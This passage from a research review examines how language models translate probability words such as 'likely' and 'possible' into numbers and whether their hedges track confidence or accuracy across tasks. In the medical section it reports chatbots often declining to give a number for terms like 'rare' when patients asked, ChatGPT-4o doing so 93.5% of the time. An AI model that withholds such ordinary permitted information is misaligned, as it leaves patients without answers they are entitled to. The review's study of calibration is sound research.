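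Tao, Yeh and colleagues trained a small model to convert sentences into confidence scores, partly because large models' scores for a hedge depend on how likely they already rate the statement to be. On the test sentences, the small model's typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. But those sentences were unusually easy to agree on. The researchers began with 50,000 human ratings and kept only the 12,762 that fell within one standard deviation of the average for their confidence level. They then kept only sentences with at least three remaining ratings, which left about 1,600 out of 10,000. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others must have been honest disagreement, since the researchers themselves say that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

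### Whether the order survives

Defenders of probability words can accept that context changes the probability a word stands for and still claim that the words keep their order. "Likely" may mean 75% in one setting and 40% in another, but it could still mean a higher probability than "possible" in both. Petridis and colleagues found that models' readings match people's more closely on the order of the words than on the probability each word stands for.

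The reply works when both words describe the same event. Suppose "possible" on its own means 45% to the student who weights the word and the base rate equally. For an event with a base rate of 80%, the student takes "possible" to mean 62.5% and "likely" to mean 75%, so "likely" still means the higher probability. But if "likely" describes a different event with a base rate of 10%, it means only 40%, which is lower than the 62.5% for the "possible" event. With these numbers, the order reverses whenever the reader gives the word less than about 74% of the weight.

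Chatbot users usually compare hedges on answers to different questions, so they need the harder kind of order. AUROC tests whether a model's hedges have this order, because it compares right and wrong answers across a whole set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.82, which shows that a useful order can hold across many different facts, though GPT-5's score of 0.53 shows almost none.

### Ranges, and words with numbers beside them

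A writer can also keep the word and add a number. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only that a side effect was "very common" estimated its probability at 75% on average, while those who read "very common, 40 out of 100" estimated it at 54%. Adding the number halved the average error, from 36 points to 18. The second group's average estimate was still 14 points above the stated figure. The words "very common" may have raised their estimates, but confirming this would require a group that saw only the number.

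A range can also show how firm the estimate is. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, developed prompts to elicit models' uncertainty about both the answer and the probability itself. They report that this makes the models' stated uncertainty more faithful.

When a number or range gives the probability, the words around it can convey other things. A chatbot could write that a drug carries "a 10–15% risk of hearing loss, so it is worth having your hearing tested". The range gives the probability, and the rest of the sentence gives the direction that a bare number lacks. A sceptic could accept this, because no word has to stand for a probability. The range still has to be right, and a model that is badly calibrated in words may be just as badly calibrated in numbers.

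## Do different models read the same word as the same number?

For most probability words, larger recent models give similar numbers, and those numbers are close to the ones people give. Small models agree less, and even the large ones differ on "possible". Agreement is also lower when the word appears in a sentence instead of on its own.

### Eleven words on their own

Petridis and colleagues made the broadest comparison, putting each of eleven expressions to 19 models ten times. The models ranged from Mistral-7B, a small open model, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. They also put "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people do, with hardly any variation between models, but the prompt had just defined 0, 50 and 100 in nearly the same terms, which weakens this evidence.

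For the other words, the models tended to give higher numbers than people. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. That is a difference of about 11 points, or 5.5 per word on average. The combined difference is about 7 points for "probable" and "improbable", and 3 for "very likely" and "very unlikely". The average shift per word is therefore no bigger than the 6-point gap between the two human averages for "likely" given earlier, 66% and 72%.

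In their abstract, Petridis and colleagues single out negative words such as "unlikely" as the ones that models read too high, but their own tests support this only weakly. The models' numbers exceeded people's by about 2 points more for negative words than for positive ones, and the median difference was only 0.9 points. The difference was right at the usual threshold for significance in one statistical test and just missed it in another. It wasn't significant when the models had to explain their answers. The researchers call it "suggestive rather than established", which seems right.

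Asking the models for three or four sentences of reasoning along with the number had a larger effect on consistency. Each model's ten answers for a word usually became more alike, but different models' answers moved further apart. Someone who checks a chatbot's reading of a word by asking several times for a number and an explanation may therefore get a steady answer that another chatbot wouldn't give.

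The explanations also show that some odd readings were misunderstandings of the task. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" near zero and sometimes at 50%, and once it reversed the scale and answered 90%. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often anyone would type its prompt. Several larger models gave more varied numbers for "possible" when they explained their answers. They may have been switching between the word's two uses, but ten answers per word are too few to show whether the readings fall into two groups.

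### From a number to a word and back

An average close to people's doesn't show that any one model uses its words consistently. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for the word or short phrase that best described that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The round-trip error is the distance between the number that went in and the number that came back:

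error = |x − x̂|

Suppose x is 62 and the model answers "likely". When asked what "likely" means, it answers 70, so x̂ is 70 and the error is 8. The researchers made each trip five times. If the model answers "likely" and then 70 four times, and "probable" and then 68 once, the errors are four 8s and one 6, which average 7.6. A model's score is its average error over 150 trips.

A model that always returned 50 would have an average error of 25, since the starting numbers lie anywhere from 0 to 50 points away. A useful model should have a smaller error, but none can reach zero, because several numbers have to share a phrase. If a model's phrases stand for k different values, the error is smallest when those values are evenly spaced and each covers a stretch of the scale 100/k points wide. The starting number is then at most 50/k from the nearest value, and 25/k away on average. With ten values,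 the lowest possible average error is 2.5 points.

These are eight of the 19 results:

| Model | Distinct values (k) | Floor (25/k) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |
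| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 |

Twelve of the 19 models had an average error below 9 points. GPT-5.4 came closest to its floor and nearly always chose the same phrase for the same number. Gemma4 8B used about three different phrases in five attempts, but still scored better than it would have by always answering 50.

The bottom three models in the table and Qwen-14B had average errors above 25, the error from always answering 50. Their words may still carry plenty of information. A model that answered only 5 or 95 and picked the correct side nine times out of ten would have an average error of about 25.5.

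The researchers therefore shuffled each model's results 5,000 times, randomly pairing its starting numbers with its returned numbers, and counted how often the shuffled error was as low as the real one. Mistral-7B's result was consistent with chance, and Llama3-8B's was borderline. GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen-14B clearly did better than chance.

Larger models seem to have lower errors than smaller ones from the same company. The error was 4.6 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano, and the larger Gemma4 model scored 7.6 against the smaller one's 20.7. With only two or three sizes in each family, the pattern could be partly luck, but a company's cheapest model may not interpret "likely" as accurately as its best one.

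A low error shows only that a model is consistent with itself. A model that took "unlikely" to mean 80% in both directions would also have a low error, so the evidence that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 agree with each other can come only from the first experiment.

### Words in a speaker's sentence

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested 14 expressions of uncertainty in sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". They asked 94 people in the United States and ten models how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Nobody could know about the boss's pets, so the answer had to come from the word. People answered in steps of 5 points.

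Earlier, Sileo and Moens (2023) tested whether models could tell which of two expressions was stronger and reason about combinations of them. Both tasks were hard for the models of the time. Belem and colleagues point out that the study didn't collect numerical readings or compare models with people. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) later tested models on inferences from "probably", "might" and "must".

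Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the percentage of people who gave the same answer. If 30% of people put "likely" at 80%, an answer of 80% scores 30. Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than the average person.

At least some of the models' lead over people probably came from the score, which favours anyone who always gives the most popular answer. Suppose people's answers for a word split 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% between four numbers. A model that always picks the first number scores 30. A person chosen at random scores 25.5 on average, because 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.255. The models reproduced the order and roughly the level of the human readings, but their answers varied much less than people's.

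The gap between a model's average reading and the human average is easier to interpret. Over the 14 expressions, it was 4.1 points for Gemini, 4.6 for GPT-4 and 21.4 for OLMo 7B, a small open model. Random answers would give a gap of about 25, so OLMo 7B did not do much better than chance.

The researchers then used statements that most people could check from general knowledge, some true and some false. They still asked what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement shouldn't have affected the answer. But the six models that had matched people best gave readings that were on average 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger difference than people showed. On 400 more statements from school science, nine of the ten models showed the same effect, with gaps of about 6 to 17 points.

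The formula from the base-rate experiments treats a reading as a weighted average of the word and the reader's prior belief. If a model is sure which statements are true, a gap of 7 points means that its belief gets 7% of the weight and the word gets 93%. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points, so the two would get about equal weight. A model that reads "possible" by itself as 51% could therefore read it as roughly 25% in a statement it is sure is false and 75% in one it is sure is true.

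This matters when a chatbot summarises someone else's work. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two studies that both called their finding "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main cause of climate change, but when the finding was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that a study suggests a "possible link". Both headlines would mislead a reader who wanted to know how sure the scientists were, though many editors would approve of the second because the vaccination claim is false.

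Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on models newer than the original ten, which were from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues left out speakers and statements to study the words alone. It is therefore unknown whether GPT-5.5 would let its own beliefs affect how it interprets a speaker's "possible".

### Medical questions

There is somewhat newer evidence on context from medicine. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, wrote questions that a patient might ask about terms such as "rare" and "likely", and put them to four chatbots in March 2025. The chatbots often wouldn't give a number. ChatGPT-4o declined 93.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30.9%. The researchers then required a single probability. These are some of the average readings for a mild condition and a calm patient, beside the human averages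 from an earlier meta-analysis:

| Term | People | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "likely" | 71.9% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 66.8% | 67.8% |
| "probable" | 69.9% | 69.8% | 75.0% | 63.0% | 70.2% |
| "common" | 58.7% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| "possible" | 43.3% | 24.7% | 55.5% | 13.8% | 26.2% |
| "unlikely" | 17.7% | 18.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 20.5% |

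A patient could switch between these chatbots and get nearly the same meaning for "likely" or "unlikely", but for "possible" the highest number is four times the lowest. The chatbots don't always rank the words in the same order either. Grok put "possible" below "unlikely", and Claude did the same with "common".

Drug leaflets may explain why the chatbots' numbers for "common" are low. European guidance on drug labels uses the word for side effects that affect 1% to 10% of patients, and a model that has learned this usage from leaflets would give lower numbers. But all four chatbots still gave numbers above 10%, so none followed the official definition.

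Jackson and colleagues also varied the severity of the condition and whether the patient sounded anxious. The number the chatbot gave changed significantly for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term. Statistically significant changes can be small, but these make it hard to treat a chatbot's answer to one calm question as its fixed meaning for a word.

### Choosing between a word and a number

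Researchers can also test how a model reads a word by making it choose between lotteries. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) offered seven models a choice between two lotteries with the same $100 prize. One gave the chance of winning as a number and the other as a word, such as "likely". They raised the number from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points and looked for the point at which the model chose each lottery half the time.

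Suppose a model picks the numerical lottery in 100 of 256 trials when that lottery offers a 55% chance, and in 180 of 256 when the lottery offers 65%. Half of 256 is 128, which is 28/80 of the way from 100 to 180. The word therefore corresponds to 55 + 10 × 28/80 = 58.5%.

| Model | "almost certain" | "likely" | "possible" | "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.5% | 65.0% | 55.0% | 3.3% |
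| Mistral-7B | 96.8% | 57.5% | 52.2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 50.1% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2% | 45.7% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6% | 42.4% | 38.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 41.8% | 36.3% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 19.9% |

Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the models rank the words in the same order but give them different values. The values clearly differ, since "likely" ranges from 4.8% to 65%. The order of these four words is the same in six of the seven models. Qwen2.5-7B is a large exception for such common words, since it gave "likely" less than a quarter of the value it gave "unlikely".

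The order might have looked worse with other wording. The researchers first tried longer phrases but dropped them because the results were erratic. In one trial, Qwen2.5-7B preferred a lottery with a 15% chance of winning to one where winning was described as "extremely certain".

The values in the table also reflect more than what a model takes a word to mean. A model that reads "likely" as 70% might still choose a definite 60% chance over a "likely" one because it avoids vague odds, as many people do. That would help explain why every model valued "likely" below 80%, the researchers' human figure, which comes from people who said what the word meant and never had to bet on it. Values close to 2.5% or 97.5% are at the ends of the scale, probably because the model made the same choice at every number offered. So the lotteries are good evidence that models act differently on the same word,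 but poor evidence that they would give such different numbers if asked directly.

### The prompt, the temperature and the human benchmark

Petridis and colleagues used one fixed wording for each kind of question, so some of the differences they found could depend on that wording. They also left each model at its default temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. That matches what most users get, but defaults differ between companies, and a model with a higher default will look less consistent.

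Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, varied both, but tested the opposite direction, from numbers to words. They gave nine models sets of 100 probabilities, as if from a forecasting program, and asked them to describe the likelihood with one of the seven IPCC terms. They used ten paraphrases of the instructions, ten temperatures and six settings, from cancer to restaurant recommendations. GPT-5.4 chose the same term every time it saw the same forecast, and neither the temperature nor the setting made much difference. Its choices differed from the terms' reference values by about 8 points on average. Most of the other models, nearly all of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points, and the setting often affected their choices.

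This makes it less likely that GPT-5.4's results in the word-to-number test depend on one prompt or one temperature. There is more reason to doubt the small models' results.

The choice of human benchmark is a bigger problem for any claim that models read words too high. Petridis and colleagues used surveys from 1990 and earlier, and acknowledge that people's usage may have changed since. The human figure for "possible" is about 37% in those surveys, 43% in the meta-analysis that Jackson and colleagues use, and 46% in the pooled table given earlier. Wang, Lin and colleagues take 60% from the survey by Belem and colleagues, though this may be the most common answer and not an average. The models' average of 51% is 14 points too high compared with the 37% figure and 9 points too low compared with the 60% figure. In Belem and colleagues' survey, the figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up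 to 105, so the models' total of 96 would also be too low. The models' small upward shift may therefore be due more to the choice of survey than to how the models read these words.

None of these experiments included the flagship models of late 2026, and the newest model in any of them is GPT-5.5. Larger models did better, which suggests that newer flagships would do at least as well on isolated words. There is less reason to expect this for "possible" or for words in sentences, because large models also had trouble with those.

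### Reading a word and choosing one

Petridis and colleagues warn that people will underestimate the risk when a model says side effects are "unlikely", because the model takes the word to mean a higher probability than people do. That follows only if the model means the same probability by a word when writing it as when reading it. The round-trip test supports this assumption for the larger models, at least when someone gives them the probability to express.

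But when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues had nine models choose words, the average error went the other way. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood, although GPT-5.4 did so by only about 1 point. The conflict may come partly from the reference values, which were based on expert definitions rather than how ordinary readers understand the words. Until someone tests how models interpret and choose these words against the same group of readers, it isn't safe to tell users to adjust a model's "unlikely" upwards or downwards.

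The models were much better at turning a probability such as 85% into "very likely" than at describing how firm the forecast was, meaning how much evidence was behind it. They had seven phrases for firmness, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain", but mostly used the middle ones whatever the data showed. On a scale where 1 means that stronger phrases always went with firmer forecasts, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, compared with 0.96 for likelihood. The 0.37 rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured firmness by how widely the probabilities varied.

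In all these experiments, the researchers supplied either the word or the number, so none tested whether the hedges a model chooses for its own answers match its confidence or accuracy.

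## Does a model's hedge signal the same confidence from one task to the next?

A model's hedge usually doesn't signal the same numerical confidence from one task to the next. One model's "likely" corresponds to 57% confidence on one set of questions and 96% on another. The order of a model's markers, from least to most confident, is more consistent across tasks, but mainly for broad differences, such as the one between "likely" and "possibly" or between a hedged answer and an unhedged one.

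### Marker accuracy on seven datasets

Liu and colleagues define marker accuracy for a marker W, a dataset D and a model M:

accuracy(W, D, M) = (1 / |Q_W|) × Σ correct(q)

Q_W is the set of questions in D that the model answered with W, and |Q_W| is the number of questions in that set. For each question q in Q_W, correct(q) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

They calculated this for seven models on seven datasets. Three datasets test general knowledge and common sense, three test maths, medicine and law, and one, MMLU, mixes many exam subjects. The models had to follow each answer with exactly one marker. The researchers recorded how often answers with each marker were right on training questions, and used that rate to predict how often test answers with the same marker would be right. For comparison, they also asked the models for a confidence from 0 to 100.

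When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the calibration error averaged 8.2 points. When they came from different datasets, it averaged 17.7 points, slightly worse than the 16.6 points for stated numbers. The rank correlation in the last column compares the order of the markers on different datasets:

| Model | Markers, same dataset | Markers, different dataset | Stated numbers | Rank correlation |
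|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 22.7 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.7 | 17.2 | 12.8 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.7 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 23.6 | 21.8 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6 | 24.8 | 24.5 | 0.11 |

Liu and colleagues write that markers consistently did better than stated numbers within a dataset, but GPT-4o is an exception. Across datasets, markers did worse than numbers for six of the seven models, though never by more than 4.4 points. If the marker values come from a different subject, asking the model for a number would work about as well.

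A rank correlation of 1 means that the markers have the same order in two datasets, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.21. By this measure, knowing which of a model's markers are most reliable in law helps little in predicting which are most reliable in medicine.

### Why marker accuracy follows difficulty

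A marker's accuracy tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. If a model were perfectly calibrated, each marker's accuracy would stay the same, and the model would use its less confident markers more often on harder questions. Suppose its "almost certainly" answers are right 95% of the time and its "possibly" answers 50% of the time, whatever the dataset. On an easy dataset it might use "almost certainly" in 80 answers out of 100 and "possibly" in the rest, for an overall accuracy of 86%. On a hard one it might use "almost certainly" in only 20, for an overall accuracy of 59%.

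Real models seem to hedge partly out of habit. The models tested in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If those two rates stayed the same whatever the questions, Bayes' rule would give the effect of difficulty:

odds of being right, given a hedge = overall odds of being right × (hedging rate in right answers / hedging rate in wrong answers)

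The ratio of the two rates is 0.111/0.247, or 0.45. The figures imply that the models were right about 56% of the time, which is odds of 1.25. Multiplying these odds by 0.45 gives odds of 0.56 for hedged answers, or a 36% chance of being right. If the models hedged the same way on easier questions, where they were right 90% of the time, the overall odds would be 9 and a hedged answer would have an 80% chance of being right.

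Question format matters too. Three of the seven datasets in Liu and colleagues' study use yes/no questions, including the maths one, which they rewrote to ask whether a given solution was correct. A model that guesses will be right half the time on these but only 20% to 25% of the time on questions with four or five options, so an honest "I'm guessing" can't have the same accuracy on both. Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure that models rarely had a marker with accuracy below 10%. But on a yes/no question, a marker with accuracy that low would be strong evidence for the opposite answer, so a sensible model shouldn't have one.

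Difficulty alone can't explain why the markers' ranking changes, though. If each marker's rates in right and wrong answers stayed fixed, harder questions would lower every marker's accuracy but leave the ranking as it was. Liu and colleagues suggest that a gap in difficulty also disrupts the ranking. They compared an easier and a harder set of maths problems and found rank correlations of 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for Mistral-7B. But both are higher than the same models' averages across the seven main datasets, so a change of subject may disrupt the ranking more than a change of difficulty does. Or the rankings may have been too noisy to match.

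### How much of the instability is chance

The accuracy of a rare marker is a rough estimate. If a marker's true accuracy is *p* and it appears in *n* answers, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Liu and colleagues included markers with as few as 10 uses when they compared rankings. With 10 uses and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 13 points. Two equally reliable markers could easily come out 18 points apart, and a different set of questions could reverse their order.

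The formula can also understate the uncertainty. If all 10 answers with a marker are right, the estimated standard error is zero, but even if the marker's true accuracy were 74%, all 10 would be right about one time in 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be much too small when an evaluation has little data.

Chance also weakens rank correlations. Suppose a model's markers keep exactly the same relative accuracies on two datasets, and V is the variance of those true accuracies within a dataset. The measured correlation between the datasets will then be roughly

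expected correlation = V / (V + SE²)

Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis using only markers with at least 50 and at least 100 uses. The table compares their results with what this formula predicts for a perfectly stable order, if true accuracies average 80% and have a standard deviation of 9 points, which roughly fits their data:

| Minimum uses | Standard error | Expected correlation, stable order | Average rank correlation found |
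|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 0.84 | 0.21 |

If every marker had only 10 uses, a correlation of 0.21 would be weak evidence that the ranking of markers is unstable, because even a perfectly stable ranking would produce a correlation of about 0.34. Chance can't explain a correlation that low when every marker has at least 100 uses. Raising the minimum from 10 uses to 100 also barely changed how much a marker's accuracy varied across datasets. The standard deviation was 23% of the marker's average with the minimum at 10, or about 16 points for a marker that averages 70%, and 24% with the minimum at 100.

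The stricter checks shrank the differences between markers within a dataset from 20% of their average to 12%. So some of the apparent difference between, say, "fairly sure" and "quite confident" was probably chance, although rare markers may really be more extreme.

The results for individual models are less reliable. Raising the minimum to 100 moved Mistral-7B's rank correlation from 0.11 to 0.31 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.11 to −0.10, perhaps because few markers were left to rank. The calibration errors also include every marker, however rare. Liu and colleagues found a high error of 14.4 points within StrategyQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and attribute it to the dataset's mixture of subjects. But StrategyQA has only 229 test questions. If these were split equally among ten markers, each with an accuracy of 80%, chance would produce an error of about 7 points, half of what they found.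 MMLU is better evidence for their explanation, with an error of 16.0 points on 14,041 test questions.

### Marker internal confidence on eleven datasets

Marker accuracy can change while a model's own usage stays the same, so marker internal confidence is a more direct test of usage. For a marker E, a model M and a dataset D, Liu and Cohan define it as

MIC(E, M, D) = (1/S) × Σ conf(s)

S is the number of sentences containing E in the model's answers to D, and the sum adds up the model's confidence in each of them. To estimate that confidence, they collect 20 more answers to the same question:

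conf(s) = 1 − (1/20) × Σ x_k

Here x_k is 0 if a judging model labels the *k*th answer consistent with the sentence, 1 if inconsistent, and 0.5 if it gives neither label. With 17 consistent answers, two unclear and one inconsistent, the answering model's confidence is 1 − 2/20, or 90%.

The researchers tested 13 models, ranging from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge with at most one marker per sentence. They also turned off extended reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they couldn't, so the results describe quick answers.

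They then used each marker's average on training questions to predict the model's confidence in individual test sentences. The error averaged about 12 points within a dataset and 20 points across datasets over the 13 models. These errors include variation among sentences that use the same marker, so they aren't comparable with the 8.2 and 17.7 points for marker accuracy. If a model is 60% confident in half of its "likely" sentences and 80% confident in the other half, the average is 70% and every prediction is off by 10 points, even if nothing changes between datasets. The 8-point increase from within to across datasets is therefore the better measure of instability.

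The values for Qwen3-32B show how far a marker can move. SimpleQA and PopQA ask for obscure facts, HaluEval asks whether an answer is made up, and SciQ has science exam questions:

| Marker | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 58% | 66% | 67% | 94% | 96% |
| "likely" | 57% | 63% | 66% | 92% | 96% |
| "presumably" | 56% | 59% | 55% | 91% | 99% |
| "apparently" | 60% | 56% | 56% | 90% | 93% |
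| "might" | 61% | 55% | 46% | 87% | 86% |
| "possibly" | 50% | 50% | 24% | 85% | 86% |

The confidence a hedge signals usually depends more on the dataset than on the word. Qwen3-32B, for example, was more confident in answers it called "possibly" true on MMLU than in those it called "likely" true on PopQA. Its use of these words was therefore inconsistent when measured against its own confidence, as well as against its accuracy.

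Chance is a smaller problem here than with marker accuracy, because each sentence gets a graded score instead of being marked right or wrong. The confidence scores for "likely" on PopQA had a standard deviation of 17 points, so the average over just 10 uses would have a standard error of about 5 points.

Liu and Cohan also found that a model's markers have similar values within a dataset. The standard deviation of those values was between 8% and 29% of their average, depending on the model. The models' confidence in individual sentences generally ran from near zero to 100%, but they used the same marker for sentences in which they had very different confidence, which pulls the markers' averages together. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball coach Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, even though all its other answers agreed with the claim. Its average confidence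 when it wrote "uncertain" on that dataset was 35%.

### The order with and without unhedged answers

Liu and Cohan report rank correlations of 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13 models, much higher than the average of 0.21 for marker accuracy. Much of the difference comes from counting "no hedge" as a marker. Models tend to be most confident when they don't hedge, so "no hedge" often ranks at the top on every dataset, which makes the order of the actual hedges look more stable than it is.

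Suppose four hedges rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one dataset and 2, 4, 1, 3 on another. The rank correlation is zero. If unhedged answers rank highest on both datasets, adding them as a fifth marker raises the correlation to 0.5, even though the order of the four hedges is no more consistent than before.

Liu and Cohan therefore repeated the analysis without unhedged answers. These are seven of the 13 results:

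| Model | With unhedged answers | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The average over all 13 models falls from 0.73 to 0.39. The exceptions are Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.3-70B, whose hedges have a fairly stable order of their own.

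The remaining gap between 0.39 and 0.21 may partly come from different averaging methods. Liu and colleagues took a plain average of the correlations, while Liu and Cohan used Fisher's transformation, which gives more weight to high ones. For correlations of 0.95 and 0.20, the plain average is 0.58 and the Fisher average is 0.77. Liu and colleagues also counted answers without a marker as a group, but they had told the models to include a marker every time. A missing marker was probably a lapse more often than a sign of confidence, so it wouldn't have raised the correlation in the same way.

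Unhedged answers don't always come top in accuracy either. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports how often claims that a Qwen and a Llama model made from their own knowledge were right on one dataset:

| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 80% | 71% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 42% | 51% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 28% | 30% |
| No marker | 59% | 61% |

The three levels of confidence are in the expected order for both models, with large gaps between them. One dataset can't show whether the gaps hold on other tasks, but the result suggests that broad groups of markers are easier to rank than individual ones. The values for Qwen3-32B are consistent with this, since "likely" was above "possibly" on all 11 datasets and the six markers in the earlier table were in the same order on PopQA and MMLU. The model's low correlation of 0.27 is probably due in large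 part to less common markers and to near-synonyms whose order changes between datasets.

Liu and Cohan checked whether rare markers affected their results by raising the minimum number of uses per marker from 10 to 20, 50 and 100 for five models. The rank correlations barely changed, with Qwen3-32B's going from 0.88 to 0.82. But these checks still counted unhedged answers, so they don't show whether rare hedges cause the low correlations found when those answers are excluded. Rare hedges are an unlikely cause for GPT-5, because raising the minimum to 100 left its average number of uses per marker unchanged. This implies that none of its markers had fewer than 100 uses.

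### What larger models improve

Larger models use their markers more consistently across tasks, but they don't distinguish better between them. The Qwen3 family gives the clearest comparison. The two middle columns give standard deviations as a share of the average, for one marker across datasets and for all the markers within a dataset:

| Model | Error across datasets | Variation of one marker across datasets | Spread of markers within a dataset | Rank correlation, hedges only |
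|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26 points | 27% | 24% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21 points | 27% | 24% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 points | 22% | 20% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 points | 21% | 18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13 points | 16% | 17% | 0.27 |

The error halves between the smallest model and the largest, but the markers move closer together and their order becomes less stable. These changes may have a common cause. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, all its markers have high values on every dataset. The markers then look consistent, but their values are so close that small differences are enough to reorder them. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to this, with a variation of 11% across datasets and a spread of 8% within them.

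Liu and Cohan found that larger models' hedges tended to form several distinct clusters of confidence, while smaller models' hedges mostly gathered around a single value. A large model may therefore have a few usable levels of confidence, even if it doesn't consistently distinguish "likely" from "presumably".

Larger models aren't always more consistent. GPT-5's error across datasets was 26 points, compared with 19 for GPT-5 mini. Liu and colleagues found that marker accuracy varied less in more accurate models (a correlation of −0.88). Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, which divides the variation by the marker's average accuracy, so the same change in points counts for less in a better model. They also found a correlation of 0.75 between a model's accuracy and the stability of the order of its markers, but with only seven models this is borderline statistically significant.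 The equivalent correlation for Liu and Cohan's 13 models was only 0.33.

Prompting didn't separate the markers either. Liu and Cohan told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this technique made models' hedges match their confidence better by human standards. In all four models, though, the markers moved closer together. For Llama-3.1-8B, the spread fell from 29% to 13%.

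### A translation table for each model

These results are evidence against using a single translation table for each model. If a developer translated Qwen3-32B's "likely" as the midpoint of its range, about 77%, the table would be roughly 20 points too high on SimpleQA and 20 points too low on SciQ. The midpoint would fairly summarize the model's usage but mislead people who mostly ask one kind of question.

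A table for each model and each kind of task is easier to defend. Duan and colleagues fit a separate table for each dataset, and the low errors within datasets support that choice. But those errors come from test questions that closely resemble the training questions. Chatbot users don't label their questions by dataset, and a question about whether medical costs are tax-deductible could belong to medicine, law or neither. Separate tables also need a lot of data. For each kind of task, measuring 20 markers with 100 uses each takes at least 2,000 checkable answers, and detecting a small change after an update takes more.

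A developer could instead record how much more often each marker appears in right answers than in wrong ones, then use the odds formula above to combine that ratio with the model's overall accuracy on the new task. This would correct for the task's difficulty and require far fewer checked answers per task, but it would work only if the ratios stayed similar across tasks. The low rank correlations suggest that they often don't for individual markers, though they might for broad groups such as "confident", "likely" and "not sure".

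Grouping all hedges together is more robust, but it discards most of the information. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Sorting the answers into assertive, plain and hedged gave an AUROC of only 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a user who checked only the hedged answers would miss them.

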